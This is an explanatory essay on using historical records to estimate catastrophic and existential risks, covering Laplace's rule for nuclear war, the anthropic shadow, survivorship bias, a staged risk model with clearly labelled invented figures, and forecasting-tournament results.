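The two sides are partly discussing different outcomes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set a limit on the risk of extinction, whereas much of Baum's case is about the collapse of civilisation, which he thinks could do comparable long-term harm if the survivors did not recover. He is right that 200,000 years of human survival provide almost no evidence about the risk of collapse, since civilisation in any form is only about 10,000 years old. His objection is weaker for extinction, because an event that killed everyone would have to kill even farmers and herders who depend little on satellites or power grids. But the objection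 does apply to disease, and to nuclear wars that start by mistake. If modern conditions have made natural extinction ten times more likely, the 10 per cent limit rises from 1 in 87,000 a year to 1 in 8,700, or a little over 1 per cent a century.

### What does 81 years without nuclear war show?

The record for new technologies is much shorter. It is 81 years since the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for cases like this. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next trial is

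(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After 81 years without a nuclear war, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 83 chance, or about 1.2 per cent, of one in the next year. It gives about a 55 per cent chance of at least one in the next hundred years.

Laplace's rule assumes that, before any evidence, every yearly risk from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. This assumption has little effect on the estimate unless the record is short. Baum uses another formula for events that have never happened, 1/(3*n*), which gives 1 in 243 for the same 81 years. The two formulas start from different assumptions, and 81 years is too short a record to show which is better.

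We can also apply the test that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used for natural extinction. A run of 81 years without nuclear war would have a 10 per cent probability if the yearly risk were about 2.8 per cent, and a one-in-a-million probability if it were about 16 per cent. So the record rules out the idea that nuclear war was likely in most years, but it is weak evidence for distinguishing a yearly risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. The chance of getting through those 81 years would be 44 per cent at the higher risk and 92 per cent at the lower, so the record favours the lower figure by only about two to one.

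Another weakness is that the rule gives the same answer for any event that has not happened. It gives 1 in 83 for both a nuclear war and a nuclear war that kills everyone, although both estimates can be right only if every nuclear war would kill everyone. For a technology that is three years old and has caused no catastrophe, it gives a 20 per cent chance of one next year, a figure that comes almost entirely from the starting assumption. When a record is this short, we learn more from close calls, tests of safeguards and knowledge of how the technology works.

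### Does the anthropic shadow hide past risks?

A more philosophical objection to using survival as evidence is that we were bound to find that we had survived, because if humanity had died out, nobody would be here to count the years. Our evidence therefore cannot include disasters that would have left no one to observe them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call this gap the "anthropic shadow", also the title of their paper, and argue that if we ignore it, we will underestimate the risk of very destructive events.

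Ćirković and colleagues show how survivors can underestimate a risk, using the example of a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a million years and leaves people only a 10 per cent chance of survival. Among 1,000 planets like ours, about 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on about 50 of the rest. Of the 550 planets that still had people, 50 would have had an eruption, or 1 in 11. Survivors who relied on their own past would put the chance of an eruption at 1 in 11 when it is really 1 in 2, so the true chance is 5.5 times their estimate. The deadlier the eruption, the larger the error. For an event that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history.

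Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but argues that the conclusion doesn't follow, because survival is itself evidence of low risk. A planet with frequent, deadly eruptions will probably have nobody left on it.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a planet is either dangerous, with a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption in each period, or safer, with a 1 in 11 chance. In either case, an eruption has a 9 in 10 chance of killing everyone. The inhabitants look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which their ancestors survived.

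| Evidence | Which planet it favours | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| People survived all 11 periods | Safer | 281 to 1 |
| Given that they survived, there was one eruption | Dangerous | 3.9 to 1 |
| Both facts together | Safer | 72 to 1 |

The argument for an anthropic shadow relies on the middle row. Survivors of a dangerous planet will typically find few eruptions in their past, but such survivors are rare, and the top row more than offsets this. The total of 72 to 1 is exactly what we would get from seeing one head in 11 coin tosses when nobody's survival depends on the result. Thomas therefore concludes that the observed frequency is a reliable guide to the true one if the record is long enough.

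He also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history. Her existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes, so she can treat the lack of fatal eruptions as ordinary evidence. A person on Earth may know all the same facts about eruptions. The only important difference is that one knows "I am on Earth" and the other "I am on Mars", and it is hard to see how that could change the chance of an eruption.

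Thomas's argument relies on a view, disputed among philosophers, about how to assign probabilities when the number of people who will ever live depends on the outcome. *A Pin and a Balloon*, which appeared before Thomas's paper, defends the anthropic shadow and suggests that Earth may have kept a habitable atmosphere by chance. If so, a fairly small human disturbance could tip the climate into a deadly state. On Thomas's reasoning, billions of years of habitable conditions are evidence that the climate is stable. But that evidence covers only the conditions in the record, so it is less reassuring about the changes people are making now.

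The dispute over the anthropic shadow makes little practical difference for the 200,000-year record. Thomas thinks no correction is needed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried several, and found that correcting changed their limits by less than a factor of two if the step that made humans capable of science could have come early by chance. The correction became large only if that step was almost certain to take about as long as it did, which they found implausible.

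### Ten successes and no failures

Even if Thomas is right, ordinary survivorship bias remains a problem. He gives the example of a researcher who finds ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has died of a heart attack. This shows nothing about the diet, because the researcher would have found some centenarians even if it were unhealthy. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all ten had reached 100, that would be impressive evidence.

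A list of societies that overcame a threat is hard to interpret unless we know how the author chose the cases. Suppose the list has ten successes and no failures, and we want to know whether societies in that position succeed 90 per cent of the time or only 50 per cent. If the author would have listed failures too, the probability of ten successes in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, at the higher rate and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent, at the lower rate. The list then favours the higher rate by about 357 to 1. But if the author collected only successes, we would have seen ten successes at either rate, so the list favours neither.

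Real lists are usually somewhere in between, because failures leave fewer records and attract fewer admirers.

| How likely a failure is to get on the list, compared with a success | How strongly ten successes favour a 90% success rate over 50% |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 357 to 1 |
| Half as likely | 34 to 1 |
| A tenth as likely | 2.3 to 1 |
| Never listed | 1 to 1 |

Someone who initially thinks the two rates are equally likely should be 99.7 per cent confident in the higher one if the list was as likely to include failures as successes, but only 70 per cent confident if failures were a tenth as likely to appear. Adding more successes chosen in the same way helps much less than finding out how many failures are missing. A database such as CrisisDB, which includes crises whether or not they ended well, is therefore more useful than a much longer list of admired examples.

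### What do failed predictions of doom show?

People often make a related argument from failed predictions. At a public debate on artificial intelligence in June 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun recalled earlier fears about writing, the printing press and trains. Since those fears now look foolish, the argument goes, fears about AI are probably foolish too.

But LeCun's list includes only technologies that people now consider safe enough, so its examples are selected by outcome. We could just as easily list warnings that were right, such as those about tobacco, asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs. We can't estimate from either list how often warnings are right.

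An old false alarm shows that confident, educated people can be wrong about a danger, but this only refutes someone who claims to be certain. To support the broader claim that people tend to worry too much about new things, we would need to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real dangers that people ignored, and nobody seems to have made a fair count of both. A single false alarm would be slight evidence for the broader claim if it were drawn at random from all past warnings, but people who cite one in an argument have nearly always looked for an example that suits them.

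The best version of the argument from failed predictions is about how much to trust the people who make them. Religious and secular prophets have predicted the end of the world many times, and it has never ended. If 200 such predictions have all failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one about a 1 in 200 chance of being right. A prediction of doom by itself therefore deserves very little weight. But this doesn't affect any other evidence behind the prediction. For example, the accuracy of the measurements that revealed the ozone hole didn't depend on how many earlier predictions of doom had failed.

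Failed predictions of extinction add little to the evidence already counted from our survival. If a hundred prophets each predict extinction in a different year of the same century, their failure shows that they were poor prophets, but it provides no more evidence about the yearly risk of extinction than the fact that people survived the century.

Some predictions also fail because people acted on them. The forecasts of severe ozone loss did not come true, largely because governments banned the chemicals that destroy ozone. If we count such a warning as a false alarm, we will wrongly conclude that we can ignore the next one.

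Many famous failed forecasts were not about extinction. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Far fewer did, partly because farmers adopted better varieties of wheat and rice. This is good evidence for Julian Simon's view that forecasts go wrong when they ignore how people respond to a shortage, but much weaker evidence about dangers that would leave people little time to respond.

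### From past cases to an estimate

These problems suggest a procedure for using history in an estimate:

1. State the event and the period. "A nuclear war by 2100" and "human extinction by 2100" need different evidence.
2. Choose several reference classes, including some that point to a higher risk and some that point to a lower one, and find out how the cases got into each.
3. Split the catastrophe into stages, and estimate the chance of failure at each stage.
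4. For each stage, ask what the historical cases have in common with the new danger. Where they have little in common, use a wider range.

For an engineered pandemic, we could base an estimate on natural pandemics, laboratory accidents, weapons programmes, or all dangerous new technologies, and each class of events gives a different answer. Baum cites an estimate that a natural pandemic severe enough to kill 0.1 per cent of the world's people has about a 1.6 per cent chance of starting each year, and by most estimates COVID-19 was that severe. Natural pandemics are useful for judging how often diseases spread around the world, but they are little help in judging the risk from a pathogen that somebody has designed to kill. If the classes disagree widely, we should be less confident in our estimate rather than choose the class we like best.

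The stages come from Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg's *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), which describes three layers of defence. A disaster can cause extinction only if people fail to prevent it from starting, to stop it from growing into a global catastrophe, and to survive that catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species* gives similar conditions. A catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone in all the environments where people live and leave the survivors unable to support themselves or have children, and people's attempts to understand and counter it would have to fail.

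Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the last layer resilience. Because an existential catastrophe also includes a collapse from which survivors never rebuild, it makes sense to call it recovery here and to include rebuilding. The estimate is then

existential risk = P(prevention fails) × P(response fails, if prevention has) × P(recovery fails, if response has)

Since the three chances are multiplied, halving any one of them halves the total. We can also sort historical cases by which of the three they inform. Nuclear close calls are mainly evidence about prevention. Quarantine and the smallpox campaign are mainly evidence about response, and the Black Death and the depopulation of the Americas are mainly evidence about recovery. The lifespans of states do not measure any of the three, though they suggest that we shouldn't rely on one government to maintain a defence for centuries.

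### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose we want to estimate the existential risk from an engineered pathogen over the next 50 years. The figures below are invented to show the method and are not estimates of the real risk.

| Stage | What failure means | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Someone releases a pathogen that could cause a global catastrophe | 2% | 10% | 30% |
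| Response | It spreads worldwide and kills most people | 1% | 5% | 30% |
| Recovery | The survivors die out or never rebuild | 0.1% | 1% | 20% |
| All three | Existential catastrophe | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 56 |

The range is widest for recovery, where the high figure is 200 times the low one, compared with 15 times for prevention. This reflects how much relevant historical evidence we have for each stage. We know of many accidents and epidemics, but in nearly all recorded recoveries, people had outside help or somewhere else to go.

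Suppose a historian collects every serious outbreak in several countries, regardless of how it ended, and finds that officials contained them about twice as well as we had assumed. If we think this applies to an engineered pathogen, we can halve the figures for response, which halves the total in every column. But our uncertainty about recovery doesn't change, because no number of these outbreaks can show whether a few million survivors would rebuild.

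Reporting only the middle estimate of 1 in 20,000, or 0.005 per cent, would be a mistake. Suppose the low and high figures for each stage have a 25 per cent chance each and the middle figure has a 50 per cent chance. If the three stages are independent, the average risk is about 0.07 per cent, or 15 times the middle estimate. If the same conditions decide all three stages, so that their figures are all low, all middle or all high, the average is about 0.45 per cent, or 90 times the middle estimate. Some connection between the stages is plausible, because a major war could prompt the release of the pathogen, disrupt hospitals and destroy the factories that survivors would need.

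Nearly all of that average comes from the high column. Someone who trusts the historical record more might give the high column a weight of only 1 per cent and keep half the weight on the middle column, which would lower the average to about 0.02 per cent. A disagreement about whether "history shows we will cope" can come down to how much weight to give the high column. A good record of prevention and response justifies reducing that weight, but not setting it to zero.

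### What forecasters have predicted

The Forecasting Research Institute asked people for estimates of this kind in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues describe the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another.

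In the tournament, "catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. For each specific cause, the expert forecasts come from specialists in that field.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
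|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

For engineered pathogens, the experts' median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe was about four times the superforecasters', but their estimate for extinction was 100 times higher. For nuclear war, the ratio rose from two for catastrophe to more than seven for extinction. These medians come from different people, so we can't divide one by another to get an exact chance of extinction after a catastrophe. Still, much of the disagreement seems to have been about what would happen after a disaster had become global, the stage where the historical record is least useful.

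Participants made these forecasts before the release of ChatGPT. In 2025 the Institute checked the questions whose answers were known. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. The median superforecaster expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but it happened in July 2025. People who did better on these short-term questions were not clearly more or less worried about extinction, so we can't yet settle the disagreement by trusting whichever group has the better record.

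For the Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to examine why they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Long discussion barely narrowed the gap. The groups were much closer on the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, which the concerned group put at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30 per cent. They therefore disagreed largely about how soon the danger would come, which matters a great deal if people need time to learn.

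In another of the Institute's studies, also from 2024, the median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that a nuclear conflict would kill more than ten million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. Laplace's rule gives about 20 per cent for a nuclear war of any size over the same period. The rule's figure is higher partly because it includes wars that kill fewer than ten million people. The forecasters also knew about deterrence, arsenals and current politics, which the rule doesn't take into account.

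In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, including catastrophes short of extinction, at about 1 in 6. He put the chance from all natural causes combined over the same period at about 1 in 10,000, which is well within the limits implied by how long humans have survived. He therefore attributed almost all of the risk to human activity, mainly to technologies with a short record or none.

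Luke Kemp's forecast is the hardest to compare with the others. He told *The Guardian* in August 2025 that "self-termination is most likely", but added that nobody can put a date on it. He bases this on some 5,000 years of states and empires, and their collapses don't provide a rate of human extinction. His forecast also doesn't specify how bad the end would be. It would come true if today's states broke up over two centuries and most people survived, or if everyone died in 2060.
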